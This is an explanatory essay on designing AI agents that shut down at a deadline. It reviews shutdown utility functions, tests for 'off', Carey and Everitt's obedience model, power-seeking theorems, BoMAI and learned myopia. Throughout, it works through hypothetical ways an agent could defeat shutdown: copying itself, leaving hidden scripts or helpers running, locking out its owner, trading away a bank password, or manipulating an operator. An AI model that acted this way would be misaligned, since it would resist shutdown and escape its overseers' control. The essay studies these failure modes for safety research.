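In Arbital's entry on shutdown utility functions, Yudkowsky describes a goal that would make a generally intelligent agent switch itself off and do nothing else. The agent must be one that would make paperclips if it had a paperclip goal, unlike a rock, which is inert whatever goal anyone assigns to it. The goal should also be "omni-safe", meaning that the agent would still shut down safely if it could bring about any outcome in a single action, so its safety can't depend on the agent being too weak to do harm. Arbital's *Utility indifference* extends the aim to helpers. The AI should want to keep its shutdown function, add one if its code has none, and preserve the same behaviour in any subagents or successors it builds.

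A function that rewards staying off forever isn't omni-safe, because the agent might create a helper that takes over all the matter in the universe to guard against the remote chance that something switches the agent back on. The timer has the same insurance problem, but here there is no limit on the resources the agent will use.

If all outcomes have the same utility, the agent has no reason to build a guard, but it also has no reason to switch off. Every action is equally good, so the utility function doesn't determine which one the agent takes. Yudkowsky expects the AI's internal systems to continue under their own inertia, and their behaviour might well be coherent and harmful. The laundry agent is in this position at step 601 if its objective has a fixed deadline and no further condition.

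Yudkowsky uses the term "abort utility function" for the stronger goal of also safely abandoning all earlier plans. He considers this harder and recommends working on the shutdown function first. Soares and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an agent that has begun to construct a building. If it immediately stops controlling all its heavy machinery, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down what it has built, parts of the agent must stay active for hours or days. A deadline makes this easier than a button does, because the agent knows in advance when it will have to stop. The laundry agent can lift a hot press off a shirt at step 590, whereas an agent that stops on request may have to leave the press there.

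### Tests that check only the main program

The simplest test treats the agent as a box with one output channel and counts it as off if every output from step 601 onwards is zero. A commenter on Linsefors's proposal pointed out that this definition is easy if one ignores subagents and assumes a clean boundary between the agent and the world. It would work for a program that can only print chess moves. But the laundry agent could pass the test while its basket script kept placing orders, and its own computer could keep planning as long as it sent nothing out. If the folding machine runs until it receives a stop signal, the main program would even keep it running by sending nothing.

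A reader of the Arbital entry suggested naming a shutdown action, a routine that switches the power off. The AI's goal would be to have a more than 99.999 per cent chance of carrying out this action. This goal has an advantage over maximizing the chance of shutdown, because the laundry agent can pass the threshold by trying its unreliable switch three times and so gains nothing from a guard.

An AI might escape this test by copying itself. The laundry agent could send its program to another computer at step 590 and then run the routine on the first one. It would have carried out the named action as required, but the copy would still be running. A designer could require every copy to run the routine, but the folding machine and the basket script aren't copies and have no such routine.

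### Penalizing helpers that nobody can stop

Holtman suggests addressing the helpers directly, with a penalty for sub-agents that can't be stopped. The penalty would apply only to sub-agents that the agent originally created, and he doesn't define "created" or "stopped".

A narrow definition of "created" might cover only programs the agent wrote. The agent could then buy a folding machine, or switch on one that was already in the room. A broad definition might cover everything that wouldn't be running without the agent, including the kettle the owner put on because the agent told her the laundry would take ten minutes. Hudson's penalty for creating agents that resist correction has the same problem.

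"Stopped" is no easier to define. Someone with an axe can stop almost any machine, so the definition has to limit the effort required. It also has to specify who must be able to stop the machine, since a script its owner has never heard of may run for years even though one command would end it. The penalty also doesn't make a machine stop at a deadline. A folding machine with a working stop button avoids the penalty and keeps folding at step 601 unless somebody presses the button.

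The definitions become even harder when the helpers are people. Holtman imagines his factory agent starting and subsidizing a hobby club, whose members enjoy building petrol engines that go into the agent's cars. When people press the button to end petrol car production, the agent will probably stop the subsidy. But does it have the right to disband the club? If the members want to start another one with their own money, does it have to stop them? A large enough penalty would give the agent a strong reason to try to stop them.

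### A boundary around the agent's property

To avoid such problems, Holtman suggests clearly separating the agent's affairs from everyone else's, perhaps starting with property rights. "Stop" could then mean minimizing some basic physical quantities, such as motion and the rate of certain kinds of energy conversion, in the parts of the world the agent owns.

This test works without a list of helpers. An electricity meter and a motion sensor in the laundry room would detect a running folding machine whether the agent had built it, bought it or found it there. *Shutdown-Seeking AI* proposes a similar but narrower test, which defines shutdown as computing use below some threshold. That test would not detect a machine with a motor and no computer.

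The check misses helpers outside the boundary, such as the basket script if it runs on somebody else's server, or the folding machine if the agent gives it to a neighbour at step 599. A reading at step 601 also misses anything dormant, such as a program scheduled for midnight, which uses almost no energy until it starts. Repeating the check throughout the next day would catch that program but, like a long check in the timer, would give the agent a reason to keep the owner from using the room.

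The test can also count too much. If the agent's property includes a pump that keeps the basement dry, the pump moves and uses power, so an agent facing a penalty of 60,000 would switch it off and let the basement flood. Large penalties also attract blackmail, as Holtman observes about a penalty that protects his agent's reward function. Someone who threatens to trigger the penalty can extract payment even if the threat isn't very credible. For the laundry agent, a 1 per cent chance that a neighbour will turn on a fan in the room at step 601 lowers its expected utility by 600, as much as the whole task is worth.

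### Asking a person

Linsefors looked for an objective definition of "off" and didn't find a good one. The best she could offer counts the AI as off at time T if a person at the start, shown the state of the world at T, would agree that the AI and all its subagents and successors are off. This covers the folding machine, the script and the copy, because the person applies the ordinary meaning of the words. It is also sensible to use the person's judgement from before the run, since the agent can't use the ten minutes to change it.

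But no one can show a person the future, so the agent has to predict what she would conclude. The test depends both on her judgment and on the agent's model of her, and Linsefors said she would prefer a definition that relied on neither. Nor could anyone inspect the whole state of the world. The owner could look around the laundry room and see that the machines weren't running, but she could find the basket script only by searching other people's computers. The agent gets the same credit for cancelling the script as for leaving it where she would never look, so it does whichever takes less time away from folding.

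Stuart Armstrong suggested making the agent indifferent beforehand to what the person decides, so that it would have no motive to fool her. But an agent that doesn't care what she decides also has no reason to stop its helpers to influence her decision. Linsefors's test comes closest to what an owner means by "off", but it is also the hardest to carry out.

### Helpers in a formal model of shutdown

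Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, show what follows if a designer has a correct test. They model a shutdown problem as a chain, D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U. If the laundry agent's owner can ask it to stop, the parts of the chain are:

- D₁: what the agent does before any request, including which folding machine it starts
- H: the owner's request, where H = 0 means "shut down"
- D₂: the agent's decision to obey or not
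- S: whether the system and any subagents have shut down, where S = 0 means that they have
- U: how good the result is for the owner.

Because D₂ and S are separate, the model can represent an agent that tries to obey and can't. If it started the machine without a stop routine at D₁, then switching itself off at D₂ doesn't bring about S = 0. Carey and Everitt call an agent obedient if

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1,

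where do(H = 0) means setting the request to "shut down" from outside, whatever the owner would otherwise have asked. One surviving machine is enough to break this condition, however promptly the main program stops.

They add two conditions. The agent must ensure vigilance, meaning that the person requests shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse for her on average. It must also be cautious, so that shutting it down does no harm on average. Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. For example, the laundry agent might route the washing water through a pump that only it controls.

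Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting all three conditions gives the person an expected utility of at least 0, which they treat as neutral. They also prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to a property called non-obstruction. A non-obstructive agent leaves the person at least as well off as she would be if she shut it down, even if her preferences and behaviour change, as long as she remains vigilant.

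The model also separates two designs that look alike. Utility indifference, the correction that Soares and colleagues tried, makes the agent prepare as though no shutdown request will come, so it may build helpers that won't stop. Causal indifference, proposed by Jessica Taylor in 2016, makes it prepare for both cases while ignoring its own influence on which one occurs. The agent maximizes

E[normal reward | do(H = 1)] + E[shutdown reward | do(H = 0)].

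Suppose again that leaving out a stop routine raises the value of normal work from 100 to 101 and lowers the value of shutdown from 0 to −1,000. The total is 100 + 0 = 100 with the routine and 101 − 1,000 = −899 without it, so the agent includes the routine. Carey and Everitt prove that a causally indifferent agent is obedient, and so keeps its helpers stoppable, if full obedience is possible, the penalty for S ≠ 0 is large enough, and the design already makes the agent cautious and the person vigilant. Vigilance is a strong assumption. In one of their examples, the agent manipulates the person into not asking for shutdown when she should.

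With a deadline, the clock replaces the shutdown request, and obedience means that everything is off after step 600. Dalrymple's proof carries over if his penalty applies whenever S ≠ 0. The proof requires a policy that is certain to have everything off, and an agent with a reliable switch can meet this requirement by starting no helpers. With C = 100, the agent and all its helpers are then off with a probability of at least 0.99. The penalty would also discourage the agent from starting unreliable helpers. A folding machine that fails to stop once in 1,000 runs adds an expected penalty of 60, so it is worth starting only if it folds more than four extra shirts.

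All these results take S as given, and Carey and Everitt say that how to define shutdown is still an important question that has received little attention. Pulling the plug is enough for a simple system, but it may be dangerous if the system runs an electricity network, or useless if the system has passed its work to other agents. They write that, ideally, the agent would stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user.

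### Influence that needs no helper

Ceasing to influence the world is a much broader aim than stopping helpers. A commenter on Linsefors's proposal wrote that building a subagent is just a special case of having unwanted influence, and argued that an AI could be off, with no subagents in the usual sense, and still cause a disaster. The world would look normal at the deadline, but the AI might have altered physics data so that people later run an experiment that they believe is safe and that destroys the universe.

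The laundry agent has milder ways to do the same thing. It could leave a note asking the owner to restart the folding machine every morning, or take out a subscription for baskets that a shop's staff fill by hand. Neither the note nor the shop would be on a list of machines and programs that the agent had started. Holtman models subagents, people and the weather as physical processes of the same kind, and doesn't assume that the agent sees any logical difference between a machine it controls with digital commands and a person it controls with messages, so an agent might not treat the two differently.

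The commenter is right that a perfect list of helpers wouldn't be enough. A designer can't forbid all lasting influence either, because folded shirts are a lasting influence and the purpose of the job. Separating the effects the owner wants from the rest requires some knowledge of what she values, and a test for "off" was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

A test for helpers is still worth having. False data can do great harm, but unlike a helper, it can't respond to correction by restarting itself, ordering replacements or hiding. An agent whose utility stops at the deadline also gains nothing from later disasters as such. It would leave false data behind only if doing so helped with the laundry or passing the test, or if the data was a by-product it had no reason to clean up.

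### Making stoppable helpers the cheapest

A designer can also leave "off" out of the goal and make helpers that stop more useful for the task than helpers that don't. In Soares and colleagues' building-site example, the agent leaves out a stop routine to save even a trivial amount of effort. A similarly small advantage for the stoppable version would lead the agent to include the routine. Suppose the folding machine finishes the pile with probability 0.992 if it has a stop routine and 0.991 if it doesn't. An agent that scores only the folded pile at step 600 then picks the machine that stops.

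Holtman suggests arranging this through the market. If buying components is the easiest way to make a helper, and society ensures that helpers built from these components are always cheaper with a built-in stop function, the agent will build that kind. The function could work like his stop button, where people at a remote centre keep sending the agent signed messages that permit it to continue, and the agent treats their absence as a press of the button. A folding machine with the same mechanism would halt at step 600 if its last permission ran out then, even if the main program had already switched itself off. To keep the machine going, the agent would have to steal the signing key or break the encryption, and the people running the centre can make both very difficult.

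A discount can make the agent choose a stoppable helper only when an unstoppable one would be only slightly better. If shirts count however late the machine folds them, no plausible discount would outweigh the extra shirts from an unstoppable machine. The approach therefore needs a utility function that stops counting shirts at the deadline. The agent must also prefer the stoppable helper to anything it could make for itself, including a bought machine with its receiver removed. If cutting one wire raises the chance of a finished pile from 0.992 to 0.993, the agent cuts the wire. Hudson makes a similar point about his own method, which doesn't strictly discourage an agent from blocking updates when it loses nothing by doing so. He therefore wants the agent to lose at least a little from any interference.

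Holtman's simulation offered both kinds of sub-agent at the same price, so it doesn't show how agents respond when prices differ. A better experiment would give agents jobs that go faster with help, and vary the price of stoppable helpers from slightly above to slightly below that of the other kind. The agents would need to be free to write their own scripts, hire people and modify what they bought. After the deadline, the experimenters would search for anything still active, including scheduled programs, open accounts and standing orders. They would also need to hide some helpers beforehand to learn how many their search misses. The approach would look promising if agents left almost nothing running whenever stoppable helpers were cheaper, and if more capable agents did the same. If the more capable agents began removing the stop functions, the price difference would no longer be enough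 to keep helpers stoppable.

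## What an agent can do before the deadline and what lasts after it

Even if the laundry agent and all its helpers stop at step 600, the owner is left with the effects of whatever they did in those ten minutes. Dalrymple and Shavit expect a short deadline to limit the damage, because an agent that gives no weight to anything that happens after ten minutes has no reason to acquire resources it can't use by then. Their critics think a deadline only shortens the agent's plan. A capable agent may do a lot in a short time, and it may still serve long-term aims if it trades with other agents, imitates people or runs again the next day.

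### What the power-seeking theorems assume about time

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the instrumental convergence thesis into a set of theorems. They consider an agent that always acts optimally in a world with a finite number of states, all of which it can observe. The power of a state is how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

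POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here γ is the discount factor, V(s, γ) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from s, and E is the average over reward functions. R(s), the reward for starting in s, is left out because the agent can't change it. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that is off stays off, so the off state has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can reach the better of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3.

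One result on shutdown concerns an agent that maximizes its average reward over an endless run. Suppose the agent can settle in any of ten states, including being off, and each state has a different reward. Being off has the highest reward in only one-tenth of the possible ways to assign the ten rewards to the states. In the rest, the agent avoids shutdown.

Ten minutes of folding make no difference to an average over an endless run, so this result applies to an agent that is as far as possible from having a deadline. Turner and colleagues extend it slightly by proving that an action that gains power for such an agent also gains power when γ is close enough to 1. They also prove results for every value of γ that favour keeping options open, but these require a strict symmetry, in which whatever the agent can do after one action includes a copy of whatever it can do after the other.

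Even these results are hard to apply to a deadline. A designer would have to make the clock reading part of the state and set every reward after step 600 to zero. The proofs compare a reward function with others that give the same rewards to different states, and some of those would put rewards after step 600. A result that holds for most of these functions therefore gives little evidence about one with a deadline.

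In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner shows that how power-seeking an action is depends on the discount rate, and suggests that short-sighted agents might gather short-term power and far-sighted ones long-term power. Suppose one door leads to three dead-end rooms, and another leads to a corridor that opens onto ten rooms. With random rewards as before, the best of the three rooms is worth 0.75 on average, the corridor 0.5 and the best of the ten rooms 0.91. An agent that looks only one step past the door therefore has more power behind the first door, while one that looks further ahead has more behind the second.

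The action that gives an agent more power isn't always the best one. In one small example from Turner and colleagues, the move with more power is optimal for only a third of the random reward functions. They call this a detour, and a short deadline leaves less time for detours. The theorems therefore give no reason to expect an agent with a deadline to gather resources without limit, but they don't show that it will avoid seeking power during its ten minutes.

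### Two minutes to secure a ten-minute job

Dalrymple thinks a timer agent has much less motive to resist an early stop than an agent without a deadline, for which even a tiny chance of shutdown puts at risk everything it could ever get from the universe. An agent with ten minutes to fold laundry has no reason to start taking over the world if that takes at least a day.

He also gives an exception, which is that an agent able to make itself secure in two minutes might find it worthwhile if it thought the chance of an early shutdown was above 20 per cent. The figure comes from comparing eight minutes of certain work with ten minutes that the agent may lose. For a run of T minutes, securing itself is worthwhile if T − 2 > (1 − p) × T, or p > 2/T, where p is the chance of an early shutdown that would make the agent lose the whole job.

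| Length of the run | Chance of early shutdown above which two minutes of securing pays |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20% |
| 1 hour | 3.3% |
| 1 day | 0.14% |
| 1 year | 0.0004% |

The threshold is higher if the shutdown would come later. Securing itself takes the laundry agent two minutes, so it folds 32 shirts instead of 40. If the owner might stop it at step 300, when it would have folded 20, it does better by securing itself only if p is above 40 per cent. If she would stop it at step 480 or later, it never does better by securing itself, because it will have folded at least 32 shirts by then anyway.

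A faster agent needs less reason to take control. If it can lock the owner out in ten seconds, the threshold for a ten-minute job falls from 20 per cent to 1.7 per cent. The deadline still limits what the agent gains from control, but as the agent's abilities grow, it needs less time to take control.

### When a shorter horizon makes things worse

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Shavit's proposal by imagining a range of horizons from very long to very short. An agent with the right goals does best with an unlimited horizon. As its horizon shrinks, it becomes more harmful, because it will destroy resources for quick gains. Eventually it is too short-sighted to do much damage, and people can control it fairly easily.

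Suppose the laundry agent must choose one of two methods at the start. It can fold by hand, at one shirt every 15 steps, or use a hot press that folds one every 5 steps. The press burns out after 30 minutes and destroys the room's wiring, so nobody can do laundry there again. With a horizon of a day, the agent folds by hand, because it can fold 5,760 shirts that way and only 360 with the press. With any horizon between 5 steps and 90 minutes, the press folds more shirts, so the agent ruins the room. Below 5 steps, the agent is harmless again because it can't finish even one shirt. If it could change methods during the run, it would use the press in the last half hour even with a deadline a day away.

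The turning point depends on what the agent can do. If a more capable agent could press a shirt in a single step, the harmless range would disappear. Demski thought a very capable AI might do a lot of damage within hours, and that even a horizon of seconds was risky because people would be relying entirely on its inability to do much in that time.

An agent with bad goals is different because its long-term plans are already dangerous. Shortening its horizon may help from the start, or may replace a slow takeover with quick destruction. Demski's argument is still a good reason not to assume that halving the horizon halves the danger.

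### Trading with agents that have longer aims

The laundry agent may also trade with someone who cares about what happens after the deadline. John Wentworth pointed out that it could create a long-lasting program that gathers resources, then offer those resources to another agent in return for help with the laundry now. Dalrymple agreed and added trade to his list of the timer's limitations. Suppose a neighbour will lend a machine that folds 20 extra shirts if the agent leaves behind a program that earns money for him. Writing the program takes 60 steps, in which the agent could have folded 4 shirts, so it gains 16 shirts overall.

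The neighbour shouldn't accept a promise that falls due after step 600, because the agent will then have no reason to keep it, so he would want the program running before he lent the machine. If the shutdown test covers helpers, the agent would face the timer's penalty of 60,000 and refuse the deal. But it could instead give him the password to the owner's bank account, which isn't a helper and takes no time to write.

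Another commenter suggested that a network of agents could seek power in the long term even if every agent in it had a deadline. For example, if a new laundry agent starts every five minutes and runs for ten, two are always running. An agent near its deadline has little use for its machines, but the newer agent can still use them and will fold laundry in exchange for them. So each agent has a reason to acquire machines that hold their value. The stock of machines can keep growing even though no agent plans more than ten minutes ahead, much as short plans can compound under a steep discount.

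This chain is weaker if everyone knows which agent will be the last. That agent will pay only for machines it can use itself, which limits what the agent before it will pay, and so on back to the first. If the owner runs only one agent at a time, no two agents can bargain with each other.

### Imitating people who plan ahead

Some objectives directly reward long-term behaviour. Dalrymple gives the example of an agent that is meant to imitate people, who don't share its deadline. Suppose the laundry agent gets a point for every step on which it acts as a professional housekeeper would. The housekeeper might spend two of her ten minutes ordering supplies for next month and persuading the owner to hire her again. The agent earns points by doing the same, although it gets none for anything that happens next month.

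The deadline does not help here, because the agent gets its points before step 600 and the consequences come later. A quantilizer that draws on human plans has the same problem. The designer would have to remove such behaviour from the examples, which is difficult when preparing for the future is part of doing the job well.

### The same agent every day

An owner who wants her bank balance to keep growing will probably restart Shavit's one-day trading agent the next morning. One commenter argued that the daily copies would therefore have an incentive to coordinate, because today's copy earns more if yesterday's set up a profitable trade. The owner could use a different agent each day, but she would lose the profits from planning across days.

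Another participant replied that today's agent has no reason to help tomorrow's, because tomorrow's agent can't help it in return. For example, suppose a trader normally earns $10 a day and can spend $1 to set up a deal that gives the next day's trader an extra $3.

| Today's copy | If yesterday's copy prepared a deal | If yesterday's copy didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares a deal for tomorrow | $12 | $9 |
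| Doesn't prepare | $13 | $10 |

Today's copy earns a dollar more by not preparing, whatever yesterday's copy did. But if every copy in a long series prepares, each one after the first day earns $12, compared with $10 if none of them prepare. The first commenter compared an agent built for one-day profit with one that plans ten days ahead and expects a new copy of itself every morning. The ten-day planner would earn more per day over, say, 100 days, so training for one-day profit should produce it.

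His opponent answered that today's copy can check whether yesterday's prepared a deal, take the $3 and then do nothing for tomorrow. This follows from causal decision theory, under which an agent should judge an action only by its effects, because nothing today's copy does can change what yesterday's did. The first commenter agreed that cooperation is irrational under that theory, but said it is rational under some rival theories, in which an agent can treat its copies' choices as linked to its own. He added that the trader needn't reason about cooperation at all, because preparing deals could simply be how it acts.

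Adopting a rival decision theory is not always enough to keep identical copies cooperating. An agent using evidential decision theory judges an action by what the action is evidence for. Before the agent looks at the account, preparing a deal is evidence that yesterday's copy also prepared one, so preparing is worth $12 and not preparing is worth $10. Once it has seen the $3 in the account, its choice is no further evidence about yesterday, so it does better by not preparing a deal. To keep cooperating, it would have to choose one policy for all the copies and stick to it after looking.

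The argument about training depends on how the designer compares traders, but not on the agent's decision theory. One participant suggested scoring a trader by its profit in a market where it has always traded, minus the highest profit any trader could make in that market. This measure favours the short-sighted trader, which doesn't prepare deals and scores 10 − 10 = 0, over one that prepares deals and scores 12 − 13 = −1.

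The same participant found a loophole. Suppose the trader that prepares deals also sets a trap that costs any successor $2 if it doesn't prepare a deal. Skipping the preparation then earns only $11, so the trap-setter scores 12 − 12 = 0 and ties for the best score. The first commenter doubted that anyone could set such a trap in a stock market. The reply was that it might well be impossible with stocks alone, but an AI could have other options.

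### A sealed room

A time limit gives more protection if the agent can't affect the outside world until its rewards are final. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) uses this principle in a design called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. "Myopic" means that the agent counts only the rewards of the current episode.

The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and all its remaining steps earn 0. The agent can influence the outside world only through what the operator does after he leaves, when its rewards for the episode can no longer change, so gaining power outside can't raise its reward. The neighbour's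 deal is also impossible, because the neighbour can't lend anything while the door is closed.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, describe a room that they think a nation or a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes. Near-vacuums separate the layers, and a metal cage around the outside blocks radio signals.

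The agent still has to learn how its rewards work. Two explanations may fit its experience equally well: the reward is what the operator types, or it is whatever the computer's memory contains. If the agent believed the second, it might trick the operator into starting something outside that later alters the memory. Cohen and colleagues therefore give each explanation a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the amount of memory the explanation needs to predict events during an episode and β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, an explanation that needs five more units of memory than another starts with a hundred-thousandth of the other's weight. Keeping track of the outside world during an episode takes memory, so the weighting favours explanations in which the outside world stands still until the door opens.

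They call an explanation benign if an episode's rewards don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. Their results rest on two main assumptions:

- The agent's possible explanations include the true one, and its possible descriptions of a human mentor, who sometimes takes over for a whole episode, include the correct one.
- Any sufficiently accurate explanation that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one.

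Under the first assumption, the agent eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. Under both, and provided that nobody tampers with the computer,

P(from some episode onwards, the agent always plans with a benign explanation) → 1 as β → 0.

Designers can bring this probability as close to 1 as they like by making β small enough. But they can't tell from the theorem which episode marks the change, and the agent could be dangerous before then. The proof doesn't cover this earlier period, but Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This seems plausible, especially if the mentor demonstrates it early.

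The second assumption also needs evidence. Cohen and colleagues looked at successful programs for ten simulated control tasks. The widest layers of the neural networks had 8 to 24 units for tasks whose state takes two to four numbers to describe, and 400 and 1,600 units for the two tasks whose state takes 24 numbers. This fits the idea that larger environments take more memory to model, but none of the larger environments contained a smaller one, as the outside world contains the room. Cohen and colleagues suggest testing that case next.

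Inside the room, the agent still has a motive to manipulate the operator into staying until the episode's time limit, because it loses reward if he leaves early. It could also threaten to cause damage outside unless he gives it high rewards. Cohen and colleagues reply that the agent can act outside only through him, so he can defeat the threat by doing nothing when he leaves.

The agent also earns its reward for convincing the operator, even if its answer is wrong. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people can find the mistake and try again, perhaps by asking for the best argument against a proposal in the next episode. This reply works if a wrong answer fails harmlessly, but not if a design fails only after people have built it and come to rely on it.

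They call the algorithm "wildly intractable" because it has to consider models of the entire world. Under the stated assumptions, the design shows that an agent can be very capable without having a reason to seek power outside, but no one could build it.

### How much a short run can achieve

BoMAI can only show text to one person, so it can't fold laundry. Dalrymple saw a more general limit on tasks with deadlines. He wrote that any abilities and time limit sufficient for saving the world would also be sufficient for taking control of it. The agent would probably prefer to take control, because it could then secure its goal for the rest of the run, and people couldn't easily repair the damage after the deadline. Shavit accepted that his one-day agent couldn't stop another group from building a dangerous AI, because this would require effects that last longer than a day.

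Dalrymple's claim is most convincing for tasks that an agent would have to carry out against opposition. Other large tasks depend on cooperation. An agent might design a vaccine in a week, after which people spend a year testing and making it. How quickly it can design a vaccine is little evidence of how quickly it could overpower everyone, so a deadline could in principle leave enough time for the first but not the second. The agent's designers would still have to estimate both times for a system whose abilities they may not know.

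Demski discussed a way to get long-term value from a very short-sighted system. People rate each action the system could take by where they think it would lead, and the system picks actions that rate well without calculating their distant consequences. If the ratings reflected those consequences perfectly, the system would behave exactly like a far-sighted agent with the right goals, and the short horizon would add no safety. The advantage comes from using ratings that people trust more than the agent's own long-range calculations. However, a system may learn to plan ahead to predict the ratings.

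However, people can't take a flaw into account in their ratings if they can't detect it. A commenter on Dalrymple's timer imagined an agent that meets its deadline by building a skyscraper that has a hidden flaw and collapses soon afterwards. Folding laundry avoids this problem because the owner can inspect all 40 shirts at step 600. For a skyscraper, the designer would have to give the agent smaller tasks, such as calculating the load on one floor, and have engineers check each result before anyone uses it.

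## Do trained systems acquire the deadline they are given?

A shutdown timer, a penalty for time and a goal of being shut down all rely on the agent pursuing the objective its designer wrote. Developers of modern AI systems rarely program a goal directly. They train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting it to score better on the objective, and the resulting network may score well for reasons nobody intended. Inner alignment is the problem of matching the learned goal to the training objective, and Dalrymple lists it among his timer's limitations. He warns that unless training is certain to find the best policy, it may produce a system that plans without a time limit in situations unlike those it trained on.

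### Goals that fit the training equally well

Suppose the laundry agent trains on thousands of ten-minute jobs, and the basket always runs out just before step 600. An agent that learned to switch off by step 600 would behave exactly like one that learned to switch off when the basket is empty. If the owner later puts twice as much laundry in the basket, the second agent keeps folding past the deadline.

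A commenter on Shavit's one-day agent saw a similar difficulty with clocks. A designer could train a system to send a shutdown signal whenever its clock passes a given date, but the commenter doubted that this training would make it follow the actual date and shut down without harming anyone, as the designer wants. Shavit replied that the designer could write the objective into the system as code, and that a sufficiently advanced AI could understand it without ever having earned the reward. This works for a planner that looks up its objective and calculates the best plan, like the agent in Dalrymple's proof, but not for a system whose goals come from training.

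Shavit also thought that people already knew how to build an agent with a fixed horizon. Demski disagreed, arguing that designers can limit how far ahead a system's explicit planning looks, but other parts of the system may plan too. His example was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its horizon is in effect a single token, but it probably plans further ahead because thinking about the rest of a sentence helps to predict what comes next. For instance, having some idea of the noun makes it easier to choose between "a" and "an".

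Another participant suggested a test in which researchers insert long runs of a nonsense word at random places in the training text, then check whether the model predicts that word more often than it should. Such a model would be getting a worse score now in order to make the following words easy to predict. The participant expected GPT-3 not to do this, since nothing in its training rewards it for making later text easier to predict. Demski agreed that the training process doesn't itself create this pressure, but thought the data could create some, because the people who wrote the text were planning ahead. For example, a model that learns to predict a chess program's moves may have to learn something like the program's search.

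The two of them were discussing different abilities. A deadline is compatible with thinking ahead to do well now, but not with giving up reward now for reward after the deadline. However, a system with the first ability already has much of what it would need for the second.

### A learner that can't see the clock

An agent also can't learn a deadline it can't perceive. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a task called Last Moment. The agent starts in state A. At each step it can stay there for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, and it receives a reward of -1 for every further step there.

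In a run of ten steps, the best plan is to stay for nine steps and jump on the tenth, which earns 1. Jumping on the first step would earn 1 − 9 = −8. To an agent without a clock, all ten steps look the same, so the best it can do is stay in A and earn 0. An agent that receives the remaining time as an input can learn to jump on the last step. This is why Dalrymple gives his learning algorithm the current time.

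Pardo and colleagues also added the remaining time to the inputs of a standard learning algorithm and tested it on 19 simulated control tasks, where it often did much better. One task rewards a one-legged robot for the distance it hops. With a clock, the robot learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, although it would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. This robot had learned its deadline, including indifference to whatever came afterwards.

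But a time limit in training doesn't always produce a deadline. Designers often cut runs short only to give the learner more varied experience, and they then want it to behave as though the run would continue. The difference lies in how the algorithm values the last step before the cut-off. Write r for the reward at that step, γ for the discount factor and v(s′) for the estimated value of the situation that follows:

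- If the limit is part of the task, the value is r.
- If the limit is only a training device, the value is r + γ × v(s′).

With the second rule, the hopping robot trained in runs of 200 steps but learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Someone who knew only that every training run had ended on time could easily have thought that the robot had a deadline.

### Short-sighted learners that invested in the future

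Even an algorithm that counts only the current reward can produce an agent that acts for later ones. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. It earns:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
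| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 1/2 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The one-day trader faces similar incentives when deciding whether to prepare a deal for tomorrow's copy. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should have ignored the next step and defected.

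With a basic learning algorithm, it almost always did. Adding population-based training, which trains many learners side by side, changed the result. At regular intervals, this method replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of learners from the best fifth and slightly changes the copies' settings. Learners from large populations often cooperated. Each learner still updated itself using only its current reward, but the outer process compared learners on rewards that depended on their earlier actions, so it favoured those that had invested.

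This explanation is incomplete, because some populations cooperated even when the outer process acted after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also acted on a correlation between cooperation and high rewards, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too. The evidential trader reasons this way about its copies, but the agents here didn't need to reason at all.

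They found a similar effect without any outer selection in Q-learning, a common algorithm that estimates the value of each action. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Because it usually repeated its last action, it mostly trained on cooperation after cooperation, which gives a reward of 0, and defection after defection, which gives −1/2. Its value estimates for the two actions stayed close together, although defecting gives a higher reward whatever the agent did before.

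Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the game at every step, so that another learner receives the later reward from its actions. This reduced cooperation nearly to the baseline in most cases, though it still reached 20 per cent in some small populations. Context swapping didn't work well in a more complicated simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training improved the predictions but also changed the simulated users' interests faster and further.

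These are tiny systems, and the prisoner's dilemma agent has only one adjustable number. They still show that a reward formula with a short horizon doesn't guarantee a trained system with a short horizon. How people choose among trained systems also matters. If a company trained several ten-minute laundry agents and kept the one whose owners were happiest a month later, it would be selecting for effects that the ten-minute objective ignores.

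### Short rewards with approval for longer effects

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried to use short-sightedness to make larger systems safer. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the method resembles the rated actions that Demski discussed. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions for their immediate reward plus all the reward they lead to later. MONA trains it to maximize

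immediate reward + approval,

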